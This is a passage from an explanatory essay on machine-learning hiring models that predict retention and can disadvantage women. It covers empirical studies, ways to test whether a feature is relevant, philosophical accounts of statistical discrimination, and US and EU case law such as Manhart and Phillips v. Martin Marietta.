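Changes between generations have had a stronger effect than the feedback loop. The Canadian gap between women's and men's quit rates had almost vanished by 2002, and the younger women in Light and Ureta's study were less likely to leave than comparable men. The gap closed even though many managers in those years believed that women would quit. This is good evidence that the loop can be stopped, although those managers were not applying one rule to thousands of applicants at a time.

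An employer can also train its model on records from several workplaces, so that a few departures from one isolated team have little effect on the predictions. This works only if some of the other workplaces have a different gender balance. It may also make the model less accurate, since the models that Alidaee and colleagues built for three Mexican firms gave the same applicants almost unrelated rankings.

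Frequent retraining helps keep a model up to date as a new generation of workers arrives. But it also completes the feedback loop, because a model can respond to departures that its own selections caused only if it is retrained.

### Evidence from real employers

Researchers have observed parts of the loop in real firms, but the complete spirals described here come from calculations and simulations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used 27 months of recruiting data to compare the candidates an AI system recommended with those human recruiters contacted. On a measure of gender balance where higher scores are fairer, the system's top recommendations averaged 0.70, while the recruiters' choices averaged 0.81. Relying on the system alone would probably have reduced women's share of the candidates.

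The imbalance did not grow over the 27 months. The score for the top recommendations rose slightly, by about 0.002 a month, perhaps because the mix of men and women in the CV database changed. But nobody retrained the system during that time, so the study could not show whether retraining would have made the imbalance worse.

In an older case, employers helped create a retention gap without any software. *Gender Differences in Labor Turnover and the Development of Internal Labor Markets* examines American firms that adopted new employment policies in the 1920s. These policies dealt with some of the reasons men quit but did little about the reasons women quit, many of which lay outside the labour market. The study attributes at least part of the later difference in turnover to these policies.

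## How to test whether a predictor is relevant to the hiring goal

An employer whose model marks applicants down for a career break will usually defend the feature as relevant. In machine learning this often means only that the feature has a statistical relationship with the outcome in past records, as *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains. But a feature can predict leaving and still be a poor reason to reject someone. The employer also needs to ask:

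- Does it need people who stay, or is staying a stand-in for performance or profit?
- Does the feature still improve the prediction once the model has better information?
- Does the feature describe the applicant, or a working condition that the employer could change?

### Whether staying is the goal

Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, point out that someone must define a "good" employee in measurable terms, such as higher sales, shorter production time or longer tenure, because a model can't discover the definition itself. They accept that tenure is reasonable to predict, but treat it as one of many possible definitions, some of which may harm a protected group more than others.

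In the earlier example with a retention gap of 0.2, an employer that knew exactly how long each applicant would stay and hired the top tenth on tenure alone had an impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose the employer also knew how well each applicant would perform. If women and men perform equally well and performance is unrelated to tenure, giving tenure and performance equal weight would raise the ratio to 0.78, and choosing on performance alone would raise it to 1.

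Tenure can also be a poor guide to a worker's value to the employer. Suppose each recruit costs $3,000 to find and train. Some recruits bring in $900 a month more than their pay but leave after eight months, while others bring in only $400 a month more than their pay but stay for two years. Over two years, the employer would make 24 × $900 − 3 × $3,000 = $12,600 from three recruits of the first kind, hired one after another, and 24 × $400 − $3,000 = $6,600 from one of the second kind. A model that predicts one-year retention would score the second kind higher.

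If the job stood empty for a month before each replacement arrived, the quick leavers would still bring in $10,800. Without that delay, the worker who stays is the better choice only if a new recruit costs more than $6,000. SHRM's median of $1,300 for filling an ordinary position is far below that, though it leaves out training. For a job that takes months to learn, the full cost of a new recruit could easily exceed $6,000.

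Some turnover may help, for example when weak performers leave. *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* explains that a straight-line estimate of turnover's effect on performance captures only the net effect of its harms and benefits, averaged over the workplaces in the study. An employer whose turnover is already low could therefore gain less from reducing it than the average suggests.

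Annual reviews are closer to what most employers want than leaving dates are, but they reflect managers' prejudices. *Introduction* warns that any bias in how the target is defined is guaranteed to bias the predictions. *Conscientious Classification* (2019) raises a similar doubt about Kronos, an American software company whose assessments used statements such as "Sometimes, I need a push to get started on my work" to judge both productivity and expected tenure. Companies may define productivity differently, and a subjective definition can skew the training data against a protected group.

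Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, observe that employers often have to choose between targets that differ in how accurately they can be labeled. A target can be accurately labeled and still be the wrong one. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) cites a health-care system that used patients' costs as its target, which led to avoidable racial disparities. Leaving dates have a similar weakness, since they record exactly when a woman left but not whether her supervisor drove her out.

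Passi and Barocas also note that an employer may find another target that serves its business at least as well and disadvantages a group less. This weakens the common argument, which *Fairness Accuracy Tradeoff Myth* disputes, that a fairer model must mean worse hires. If retention is only a stand-in for performance, a model can predict retention less accurately and still select better workers.

How much staying matters depends on the job. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* argues that a hiring algorithm should rest on the essential functions of a particular position, which employers identify through job analysis, a systematic study of the work. Staying isn't itself a task, but it matters more for a trainee air traffic controller, who can do almost none of the job until qualified, than for a shop assistant who may be needed only through Christmas.

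Employers may never discuss which target a hiring model should predict. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents an interactive simulator of hiring algorithms, says that developers may take the target as given, while managers may not know that the target affects who gets hired.

### Whether the feature adds anything

Once the employer has chosen a target, it can measure how much adding a feature improves the model's predictions of that target. Psychologists who study hiring call this improvement incremental validity, and it depends on which other features the model contains.

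Kenexa, an assessment company, asked applicants for call-centre and fast-food jobs about their commute. It could also ask how long they had lived at their current address and how often they had moved, according to a blogger's notes on *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. A Kenexa manager said that people who moved more often were more likely to leave their jobs. The blogger objected that people on low incomes, who are disproportionately women, have to move more often. If frequent movers quit mainly because a move makes the commute too long, an employer could ask whether applicants expect to move soon, and their past moves might then not improve the prediction.

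To test whether the number of moves is relevant, the employer would train one model with it and one without, using the same records and the best other information available. It should then test both on recruits from a later year than the training data, because it will use the model on later applicants.

Suppose there are 1,000 later recruits, and each model picks the 500 with the best chance of staying for a year. Both models pick the same 460 people. They disagree about the rest:

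| | Picked only without the number of moves | Picked only with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 40 | 40 |
| Stayed for a year | 23 | 26 |
| Women | 28 | 12 |

When the model includes the number of moves, three more of every 500 hires stay. If each early departure costs $3,000, the employer saves $9,000, or $18 per hire, and hires 16 fewer women. At the same cost per departure, including gender in the earlier example would save about $12,000 per 1,000 hires, and the employer would hire 150 fewer women.

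Even the gain of three may be due to chance. Its standard error is about 4.3, so the employer would need more than eight times as many records to distinguish a real difference of this size from chance. I doubt that many employers have enough records to justify a weak feature this way. For a very large employer, which may have enough records, even a trivial gain can be statistically significant. An employer can judge whether the gain matters by looking at the money involved and the decisions that change.

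The rival model also has to be good. Barocas and Selbst told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that employers may keep relying on credentials because they cost nothing to check, even when better information would identify good candidates whom credentials miss. Better information about retention is sometimes easy to collect. For example, employers can add one question to the application form asking what hours applicants want.

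The employer should repeat the comparison within each job and workplace, since a feature may predict leaving only because it is correlated with where people work. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) examines nearly 34,000 people hired by an American retail chain with 1,363 stores. On average, Black workers stayed 43.5 days less than white workers. Among people in the same store, the difference fell to 25.9 days, because Black workers more often worked in stores where everyone left sooner.

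The chain's data give even less reason to use gender as a predictor. Men stayed 4.2 days less than women overall and 2.0 days less within the same store, compared with an average stay of 174 days. Neither difference was statistically significant. A gender field would have been almost useless there, and any small advantage would have gone to women.

Promotion can also make results from current staff misleading. *Validating Hiring Criteria* presents a theoretical model of a company that promotes its most productive workers. Even if education makes every worker more productive, the educated workers still in a junior job are the ones who weren't productive enough to promote, and they may be the least productive people in that job. An employer that looked only at current junior staff could conclude that education lowers productivity.

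Reinsch and Goltz describe a financial services company that had traditionally hired people with good grades from the best schools. A statistical analysis found that neither school nor grades predicted sales, while an accurate, grammatical CV did. This finding may have been useful, but if nearly everyone at the company had good grades, the company could not tell from its records how well people with poor grades would have sold. An employer can test predictors better by following everyone it hires into a job, including people it later promotes, and by hiring some applicants it would normally reject.

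A feature might also improve predictions for men and worsen them for women. *Selection Bias and Predicting Performance and Turnover*, a chapter of an HR analytics textbook, recommends testing each gender separately. One test is how well the model ranks people by their chance of staying. Another is calibration, meaning whether about 60 percent of people with a predicted 60 percent chance of staying do stay. The chapter treats it as a warning sign if the share of pairs ranked correctly differs by more than five percentage points between men and women. That threshold is a rule of thumb, and employers with few women in their records may exceed it by chance.

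None of these comparisons shows that a feature works for reasons unrelated to gender, so the employer still needs the earlier test for proxies.

### Whether the employer could change the cause

Even when a feature improves the prediction, the best response may be to change the job. Suppose a retail chain finds that recruits who need fixed hours leave sooner. At branches that change shifts at short notice, 50 percent of these recruits stay for a year, compared with 65 percent of other recruits. At branches that publish rotas two weeks ahead, the figures are 64 and 65 percent. The gap nearly disappears when rotas are predictable, so the chain could publish them earlier and hire these applicants.

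The branches may differ in other ways, such as having better managers. The chain could get stronger evidence by introducing the new rotas at different branches on different dates and comparing branches that have them with those that don't yet.

In Autor and Scarborough's data, the store where someone worked explained much more of the variation in tenure than race or gender did. Race, gender and month of hiring together explained 1.1 percent, and adding the store raised this to 10.9 percent. With so many stores, chance alone would produce about four percentage points of the increase, and local job markets probably explain some of the remainder. Still, a chain with differences this large between stores has good reason to examine how it runs them before seeking more information about applicants.

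Old records can't show how long people would have stayed under better conditions. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, notes that it is hard to know how someone would have performed without discrimination.

Two studies together suggest that raising everyone's pay would not pay for itself through lower turnover, though they cover very different workers. Kuhn and Yu's figures imply that a 0.6 percent pay rise costs a shop as much as a 10 percent increase in turnover. Light and Ureta's estimates imply that the same rise would reduce women's risk of leaving by only about 0.3 percent, and men's by even less. Changing a rota or replacing a bad manager may cost much less. An employer that pays women less than men for the same work has other reasons to close that gap.

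Rejecting likely leavers and improving conditions also have different effects on workers. A rejected applicant has to look for work elsewhere, and may leave that job just as soon. A better rota helps current staff as well as new recruits. The HR analytics chapter calls turnover prediction one of the most misused tools in its field, and says the hardest part is deciding what to do with the prediction.

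Employers can't change every condition. A hospital needs nurses at night, but an office could move its seven a.m. team meeting to later in the day.

### What happened when employers screened for tenure

The retail chain that Autor and Scarborough studied introduced a hiring test because its managers thought turnover was too high. Between June 1999 and mid-2000, its stores replaced paper application forms with computer kiosks. Applicants answered 100 questions designed to measure conscientiousness, agreeableness and extroversion, and managers received a score marked green, yellow or red. Managers still interviewed applicants and made the hiring decisions, but fewer than 1 percent of the people they hired had red scores.

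The stores switched at different times, so the researchers could compare stores that already used the test with stores that didn't yet. The test lengthened the median stay by eight or nine days, or about 10 percent, and the average stay by 18 to 22 days. It also reduced firings for misconduct and similar causes, which suggests that the chain wasn't just keeping worse workers for longer. Yet including whether a worker had taken the test raised the share of variation in tenure that the model explained only from 10.89 to 10.94 percent. A change that barely improves a measure of accuracy can still be useful, so employers should judge it by its effect on hiring and costs.

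Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than white applicants on average, but the test had no measurable effect on the racial mix of recruits. Autor and Scarborough explain this with a model much like the prediction formula described earlier. Managers already learn something about applicants from interviews. If the test is no more biased against a group than the interview, it mainly helps managers choose better people within each group. More precise evidence also lets managers rely less on group averages, which slightly helps the group with the lower average.

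The finding of no measurable effect does not rule out some harm. The main estimate was a fall of 0.27 percentage points in Black workers' share of hires, from a starting share of 18 percent, but the margin of error allows for a fall of about 1.6 points. The result also measures only the change that the test made, and the chain's hiring was still unequal. In the year after the stores had all switched, it hired 7.2 percent of Black applicants and 10.2 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.71.

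Autor and Scarborough conclude that both the test and the interviews were probably unbiased. That goes further than their evidence allows, because their main measure of productivity was tenure. If Black staff left sooner because stores treated them worse, a test that predicted their shorter stays would look unbiased on this measure. Scarborough also worked for the company that supplied the test and the data, although the data agreement's only limit on the conclusions was that they be factually accurate.

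The published version, *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), is also about race, and the earlier paper offers only indirect evidence about gender. Women were 49.1 percent of the people hired without the test and 47.0 percent of those hired with it, but this doesn't show that the test reduced women's share of hires. White workers' share fell even more, from 70.6 to 65.8 percent, and that fall disappeared when the researchers compared recruits at the same store and allowed for the date of hiring. They didn't report the same comparison for women.

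Once all the stores were using the test, the chain hired 9.4 percent of female applicants and 8.6 percent of male applicants. Women's and men's average scores differed by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. These results are some reassurance about personality tests in jobs where men and women stay about equally long, but they are much weaker evidence about a model trained on work histories from an employer where women have left sooner.

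*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced job tests for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often made exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who stayed for less time. So an employer that lets managers overrule a retention model's score can't assume they will correct the model's mistakes. Some managers may have hired likely leavers for reasons that tenure doesn't capture, but others were probably biased or mistaken.

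### How relevant a feature must be

A feature may be much more common among women even if the job needs people who stay, the feature improves predictions when the model already has good information, and the employer can't change the conditions that make the feature matter. Barocas and Selbst say there is no self-evident way to decide when such a feature is relevant enough to justify using it despite its high correlation with a protected group.

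The impact ratio, which has a warning level of 0.80 in the United States, doesn't show whether a predictor is relevant to the hiring goal. It only compares selection rates, so a useful feature and a useless one can produce the same ratio. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) also calls the 0.80 threshold a crude measure that flags some practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do.

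If a feature adds nothing, the employer has no reason to use it, and if nobody could do the job safely without it, few people would object to its use. The number of moves in the example falls between these two cases, with a possible gain of $18 per hire and 16 fewer women hired out of 500. More data would make both figures more precise, but someone would still have to decide whether the gain justified hiring fewer women.

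## Whether accurate prediction justifies unequal treatment

Suppose gender improves the prediction and the employer has nothing against women. In the earlier example with a retention gap of 0.2, consider a woman with a signal of 3.0 and a man with a signal of 2.8. She gave slightly better answers, but the gender-aware model scores him higher because men have stayed longer on average. Her chance of staying for a year is about 75 percent, and his is about 79 percent. The employer hires him and rejects her, although about three in four women with her signal would have stayed.

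The employer has made no statistical mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether it has wronged her, and why.

### The case for using gender

Every method of selecting people relies on generalisations. If the model left out gender, the employer would still judge a woman by how long other people with similar answers had stayed. Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, calls predicting behaviour from visible features such as gender a "universal cognitive strategy of rational expectation". For example, women who have faced discrimination from employers reasonably expect to face more of it.

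The legal scholar Frederick Schauer's book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) defends generalising. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) reports that he used insurance as a model, since most people accept that actuaries use generalisations to set drivers' premiums. A careful 19-year-old pays more because other 19-year-olds crash. *Statistical Discrimination* (Lever, 2016) lists higher premiums for young drivers and an employer's refusal to hire women of childbearing age as examples of the same practice. Anyone who accepts the premiums but not the hiring policy has to explain the difference. One answer is that the young driver still gets insurance and will grow older, while the woman gets no job and will face the same penalty the next time she applies for one.

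Reducing turnover is also a lawful goal, and somebody is worse off if the employer ignores useful information. In the example, ignoring gender leads to about four more early departures per 1,000 hires, and colleagues have to cover for the people who leave. The man loses a job even though he was more likely to stay. He didn't cause women's shorter tenure, so he can reasonably ask why he should be the one to lose out.

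Accurate statistics make discrimination more acceptable to the public. Nørregaard (2025), in *Accurate, Efficient, and Immoral?*, ran experiments with about 2,000 people in Denmark and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read about a public-sector manager who rejected every applicant with an immigrant or Hispanic background. About a third of Danes and a fifth of Americans accepted the decision, or were neutral about it, if the group really did differ in how likely its members were to take bribes. But in the American experiment, more than two and a half times as many people also accepted a manager who acted out of dislike for the group when the statistics were accurate. Accurate statistics don't make that dislike any better, so people may be too willing to excuse discrimination when the statistics are accurate.

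Even defenders of generalisation don't go far enough to justify an employer's use of gender to predict retention. Hinsch's chapter *Differences That Make a Difference* accepts that a statistically sound profile can still be unfair. *Stop and search the whole gang*, a Times Higher Education review of Schauer's book, complains that he stopped defending generalisations whenever they would disadvantage a group that already faced discrimination, such as women. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, quotes Schauer's reason, which was that people were likely to exaggerate and overuse generalisations about gender, and that bans on sex discrimination compensate by making people underuse them.

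A model trained on accurate records doesn't exaggerate the retention gap between men and women as a manager might. But a cut-off score still produces a disparity in hiring that is larger than the retention gap, and faulty records can exaggerate the gap itself, so Schauer's reason for caution still partly applies.

### Relevance and prejudice

In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe six accounts of what makes discrimination wrong: irrelevance, needlessly coarse generalisation, prejudice, disrespect, immutability and compounding injustice. They consider none of these accounts complete.

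Perhaps the most common objection to discrimination is that the trait is irrelevant to the decision. This objection mostly fails here because gender does predict retention, although the gain from using it is so small that the employer can call it only slightly relevant. Relevance also does not always justify a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a restaurateur who would lose racist customers by hiring staff of a certain race. Race then affects the restaurant's profits, but refusing to hire those people still seems discriminatory.

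The objection from prejudice doesn't apply to this employer, because it doesn't believe that women are inferior. If the decision is wrong, it must be for some reason other than the employer's opinion of women. The decision can still be discrimination. Under one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer commits sex discrimination even when it fires a woman mainly to keep the workplace fully staffed, because women her age are likely to be absent after a pregnancy.

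### Judging one woman by others

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a fire service that excludes women because fewer women are strong enough, when it could give everyone a fitness test instead. They consider this generalisation needlessly coarse. They accept that even individual assessment involves some generalisation, so pointing this out doesn't defeat their objection, which depends on whether the employer could get better evidence.

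Employers could often replace gender with better information about each applicant when predicting retention. No test can measure how long someone will stay in the way that a fitness test measures strength, but in the example, a very slightly more reliable questionnaire would improve predictions as much as the gender field does. If adding a question about working hours would make the questionnaire that reliable, the woman's objection that the employer didn't need to use her gender succeeds. The objection fails if the employer has already collected all the useful information, and she would then need a different one.

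Nørregaard reviews stricter ideas of what it means to treat someone as an individual. One, from earlier work by Eidelson, requires respect for a person's capacity to make her own choices. This requirement applies strongly to retention, because staying in a job is partly a choice, and a model that uses gender lowers a woman's score because of choices other women made.

Nørregaard argues that such ideas leave out a deeper wrong, which is treating a person as an object. This means reducing a person to one or a few bodily or social traits and using those traits for a purpose that goes against the person's interests in the encounter. Her main example is Jasmin, an outstanding PhD applicant. A graduate school lets Jasmin's degenerative disease outweigh everything else about her and rejects her because the disease would probably make her more expensive.

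It is less clear that a retention model reduces a woman to her gender, because it also uses her answers. Gender decides the outcome only for women near the cut-off. The requirement about interests also doesn't help separate fair rejections from unfair ones, since almost everyone who applies for a job wants it. Nørregaard's account fits an employer that refuses all women much better than one that takes a few points off their scores.

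Another objection is that gender is immutable. A woman can't improve her score by changing her gender or how long other women stayed in their jobs, and the accuracy of the prediction doesn't answer this objection. But people also have limited control over their personalities, and few would object to every personality question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that discrimination can also be based on things people can change, such as religion. Immutability makes the penalty harder to bear, but it doesn't by itself explain why gender is a worse basis for rejection than a personality score.

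### Disrespect

Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. In the version summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a decision demeans someone depends on the group's history and the decision-maker's power. Rejecting applicants for having too many syllables in their surnames would be absurd, but it wouldn't imply that a group is inferior. Rejecting women might, even if the prediction about their retention is accurate, because employers have long treated women as less valuable workers.

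Critics doubt that a demeaning message matters if it harms nobody and doesn't come from a bad attitude. A tourist who uses a slur without knowing its meaning, for example, may have done nothing wrong. A similar doubt applies to retention scores, because a rejected applicant rarely learns what lowered her score.

One way to judge the message is to imagine the employer publishing its rule, under which a woman needs a signal of 3.8 to match a man's 3.0. Many women would reasonably find the rule insulting. An employer that would be ashamed to publish the rule would have trouble defending it as respectful.

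The worry about disrespect may extend beyond gender. *You Are Not Worth the Risk* argues that employers may degrade applicants even when they rely on lawful generalisations, such as those about smokers or people from particular neighbourhoods. If so, some gender-blind retention scores are open to the same objection.

### Compounding injustice

The objection that accurate prediction weakens least is that the employer compounds an earlier injustice. Someone compounds an injustice by taking a wrong done to a person, or its effects, as a reason to treat her in a way that adds to the harm. Hellman (2017) revived this idea from a 1969 American case about a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs, in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) applied it to prediction.

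Hellman's main example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abuse victims are more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices will charge Amy more. The abuse then costs her money as well as hurting her. The insurer's data are correct, so better data wouldn't remove the problem.

The same reasoning applies to sex as a predictor. If women are worse credit risks because employers have underpaid them, a lender that uses sex to predict repayment compounds that injustice. A retention model that uses sex would also compound injustice where women left because of harassment, unequal pay or unfairly blocked promotions, but not where they left for reasons that involved no injustice. Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune.

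An employer will rarely know exactly why women left. Hellman says it should act on the best evidence it has, and that the objection carries more weight the more likely it is that injustice caused them to leave. Because the evidence on why women leave is mixed, the objection has some weight in most workplaces where they leave sooner than men. It has much more weight at the southern depot in the earlier example, where a supervisor drove women out.

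Unlike the applicant, Amy suffered the abuse herself. The supervisor harassed other women, and the applicant has never worked there. Eidelson raises a similar difficulty about race. A wealthy, recent African immigrant who has suffered little racial injustice could lose an opportunity because of a statistic that reflects injustice to others. This seems wrong even though it doesn't worsen a wrong that she suffered.

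The applicant's complaint may be stronger than Amy's in one respect. If the supervisor still works at the depot, the employer is rejecting the applicant partly because it can expect to treat her badly.

### Whether the employer is responsible

An employer might reply that it didn't cause the earlier injustice. Hellman accepts that the insurer didn't abuse Amy, but argues that it still decides whether the abuse will put her at a further disadvantage. The reply is weaker for a retention model trained on the employer's own records, because the employer may well have caused the departures.

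Eidelson has a better reply. He imagines a company that opens a shop wherever it finds unmet demand, including beside a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. The new shop makes the effects of the robbery worse, but the company's reason for opening has nothing to do with the robbery, and he thinks the company doesn't wrong the competitor. Similarly, an employer that wants skilled workers isn't using the injustice that left some applicants with poor skills, because it would want skilled workers in a just world too.

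But this doesn't justify including gender in the model. If women leave sooner only because of harassment, gender would not predict retention without the harassment. Eidelson acknowledges that his criticism could leave Hellman's account of direct sex discrimination unaffected. He also discusses Patrick Shin's argument that an employer who uses a trait such as sex as a proxy profits from the injustice that discrimination law exists to remove. Eidelson thinks this is wrong because the employer seems to accept the injustice, while Hellman thinks it is wrong because the employer adds to the harm. On either view, the employer has a reason to leave gender out.

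Part of the appeal of Hellman's examples may come from a simpler principle. Eidelson points out that Amy is already badly off through no fault of her own, and many people think it is wrong to make such a person's life worse, no matter what caused her troubles. According to Aarhus University's *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also traces some of the appeal to a separate duty. The simpler principle would protect a poor man as much as a poor woman, so it can't explain why gender in particular should be off limits.

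### Whether one firm should act alone

It may be unfair to expect one firm to ignore gender if its rivals don't. Hellman takes this concern seriously in insurance, where a company that charged abuse victims ordinary prices might have to charge everyone else slightly more and would probably lose customers to its rivals. She concludes that it may take a law to stop all insurers from basing prices on abuse.

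The employer in the example would lose much less by ignoring gender, about $12 per hire on the earlier figures. It might even gain by hiring promising women whom its rivals had rejected. Competition is a good argument for a rule that binds all employers, but it does little to justify using gender until such a rule exists. The justification would be stronger if the retention gap were much larger or each departure far more expensive.

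Hellman treats compounding injustice as one reason among several and allows that stronger reasons can outweigh it. She suggests that it may make a difference only for applicants who are slightly less promising than their competitors. These are the applicants whose outcomes a gender field changes. Where injustice probably caused the gap, the man's advantage of four percentage points seems too small to outweigh her objection.

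### Effects on women as a group

Eidelson thinks the main problem with statistical discrimination is its future effects. Using gender as a shortcut helps keep women in lower-status jobs, partly through self-confirming expectations like those in Coate and Loury's model. An employer that rejects women because of a retention gap contributes to this pattern whether or not injustice caused the gap.

The objection would apply even to perfect predictions. Eidelson argues that imperfect predictions make the problem worse, because members of disadvantaged groups are even scarcer among the people predicted to do best than among those who would actually do best. The worked example showed the same effect.

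Dorfman and Dagan (2025), in *The Powers of Discrimination*, also connect individual cases to wider injustice, and conclude that statistical discrimination in the market "cannot be deemed innocuous". But this kind of argument gives the rejected woman no special claim of her own, because hiring another woman would also help to change the pattern. A single employer also contributes very little to that pattern, although a vendor whose model screens applicants for many employers contributes more.

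Hiring more women could even leave them worse off. Eidelson gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending rules for disadvantaged borrowers, many of whom then lose their homes. Sending more women to work under the supervisor at the southern depot could be a similar mistake, so the employer would have to deal with him first.

### What equal opportunity requires

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three views of equal opportunity, which differ in what they ask of employers and in who pays.

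On the narrow view, employers should treat people alike if they are alike in ways that matter for the job. If the relevant fact is how long people would actually stay, a woman who would have stayed has a strong complaint, because the gender-aware ranking gives her about half the chance of a man who would also have stayed. If the relevant fact is the best available prediction, she has no complaint, because her score was lower than the man's. Employers can act only on predictions, so the narrow view gives her little protection once gender is predictive.

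The narrow view also lets employers choose what makes applicants alike. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that an employer could satisfy this view by looking for people who would accept very low pay, as long as it gave equal treatment to applicants willing to accept the same pay.

On the middle view, the employer should discount differences that result from past injustice. The employer would therefore ask how long the woman would stay if it treated women as well as men. In the depot example, women stayed as long as men where nobody harassed them, so she would compete on equal terms. The employer would bear the cost of any extra departures. Taken to an extreme, this view could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who can't repay it, but $12 per hire is a far smaller cost.

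The broad view, whose best-known defender is John Rawls, concerns how society is organised. It holds that people of similar ability and ambition should have similar chances of success over their lives. If women leave jobs because they do most of the childcare, the remedy might be affordable, taxpayer-funded nurseries. This view explains what is unfair about the woman's situation, but it doesn't require this employer to hire her.

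Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also discuss a principle of desert that applies directly to retention. Women who plan to have children may be more likely to take leave or quit. Under this principle, they deserve the same assessment as other applicants if they have prepared equally well for the job. A rejected woman can object on these grounds without showing that anyone treated earlier women badly.

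Taken literally, however, the principle would also rule out gender-blind retention models. An employer couldn't even consider that an applicant planned to leave in a month. The principle is more convincing if it only bars employers from holding certain reasons for leaving, such as having children, against someone.

### When the model uses a proxy

An employer that deliberately uses proxies to reject women is no better than one that uses gender directly, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue. It is harder to say what is wrong when a model learns to penalize women without anyone intending it.

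In the earlier example, a career break predicted leaving only because more women had taken one. Most of the objections to using gender also apply to using career breaks. The objection that it is disrespectful to women may be an exception, since the employer has no explicit rule against them. Men who have taken a career break also have a complaint.

Past tenure is a harder case. Suppose a woman left her last job after five months because her manager harassed her, and a gender-blind model lowers her score for the short stay. She is the victim of the original wrong, as Amy was, so Hellman's objection applies more directly here than to the gender field. But Eidelson's reply is also stronger, because short stays might help predict leaving even without harassment. An employer could avoid some of these cases by letting applicants explain why they left a job.

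Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, argues that a disadvantage in one area isn't unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. He adds that justice concerns individuals, while indirect discrimination concerns group averages. His argument is a good reason not to treat every low impact ratio as a wrong, but it does little to excuse a penalty that exists only because another employer mistreated the applicant.

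### When the model disfavours men

In a nursery where men have left sooner than women, a gender-aware model could reject a man who would have stayed for years. The objections that gender is too coarse a generalisation and that people can't change it apply to him as much as to a woman. Nørregaard's objection also applies, since she argues that it is wrong to treat even chief executives as objects.

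Other objections depend on how society has treated the group. A lower score for men may not demean them if employers have no history of treating men as inferior workers. The model would compound an injustice if men had left because parents and colleagues treated them with suspicion, but not if they had left for better-paid work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, accounts on which discrimination is wrong because it harms the worst-off groups seem to imply that nobody can wrongfully discriminate against an advantaged group. That implication is hard to accept when a man is turned down for a job because of other men's choices.

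Rejecting men for nursery jobs could also harm women. It would reinforce the belief that childcare is women's work, which is one reason employers expect women to leave.

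## What the law allows

In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, an employer generally can't lower a woman's retention score because she is a woman, even if its female employees have left sooner than its male ones. The same rule protects a man who is turned down for a nursery job because other men left. The law is less strict about proxies for gender. An employer may use a feature that excludes far more women than men if it can justify doing so, and the US government now wants to make that much easier.

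### Sex as an input

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on job discrimination, bars employers from treating any individual worse because of sex. In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court decided whether employers may treat workers differently based on accurate averages for each sex. The department paid retired men and women equal monthly pensions. Women's pensions cost more because women live longer on average, so the department required women to contribute about 15 percent more than men.

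In City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the department could not make women pay more than men into its pension plan, although nobody disputed that women live longer on average. The Court reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that many of the women who paid extra would die sooner than the average man. It held that even a true generalisation about women did not justify charging more to individual women it didn't fit.

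A retention model with a gender field marks a woman down because other women left sooner, much as the department in Manhart required larger pension contributions from each woman because women live longer on average. The employer's position is arguably weaker than the department's, because a rejected applicant loses the whole job rather than part of her pay.

After Manhart, insurers could still price by sex. The Court said employers could give each retiree an equal sum and let them buy a pension on the open market. The EU's Court of Justice went further in Test-Achats (2011), striking down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. A gender field in a hiring model is therefore harder to defend by analogy with insurance in the EU.

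An American employer can be liable for using gender in a hiring decision even if it was one input among dozens. Since 1991, a rejected applicant has needed to show only that sex was a motivating factor in the decision, though what she can recover depends on whether it changed the result. In the example with 5,000 female applicants, the gender-aware ranking rejected 4,689, about 150 of whom the employer would have hired if it had ignored gender. If the employer can prove that it would have rejected the rest anyway, it has still broken the law, but it owes them no damages and doesn't have to hire them. It could prove this by rerunning the ranking without the gender field.

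In 1991, Congress also banned employers from altering the results of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of sex. Adding points to an applicant's score because he is a man looks much like such an alteration. The ban also limits some ways of correcting a model in women's favour.

### Mothers of young children

A model can penalise some women without penalising women as a whole. Martin Marietta, an American manufacturer, refused applications from women with pre-school children but accepted them from men with children of the same age. Women made up 70 to 75 percent of applicants for the job and 75 to 80 percent of the people hired. The Supreme Court still held, in Phillips v. Martin Marietta (1971), that Title VII did not permit one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers.

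In Light and Ureta's surveys, women with a new baby were more likely to leave their jobs, and men with one were less likely to. A random forest given both gender and children's ages could therefore learn a rule like Martin Marietta's by itself, marking down mothers and favouring fathers. An employer that compared only the overall hiring rates of men and women might never notice the pattern.

The Court did leave Martin Marietta one possible defence. It sent the case back so the company could try to show that family duties affected women's work so much more than men's that an exception applied. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that this would let employers rely on stereotypes about how parents behave.

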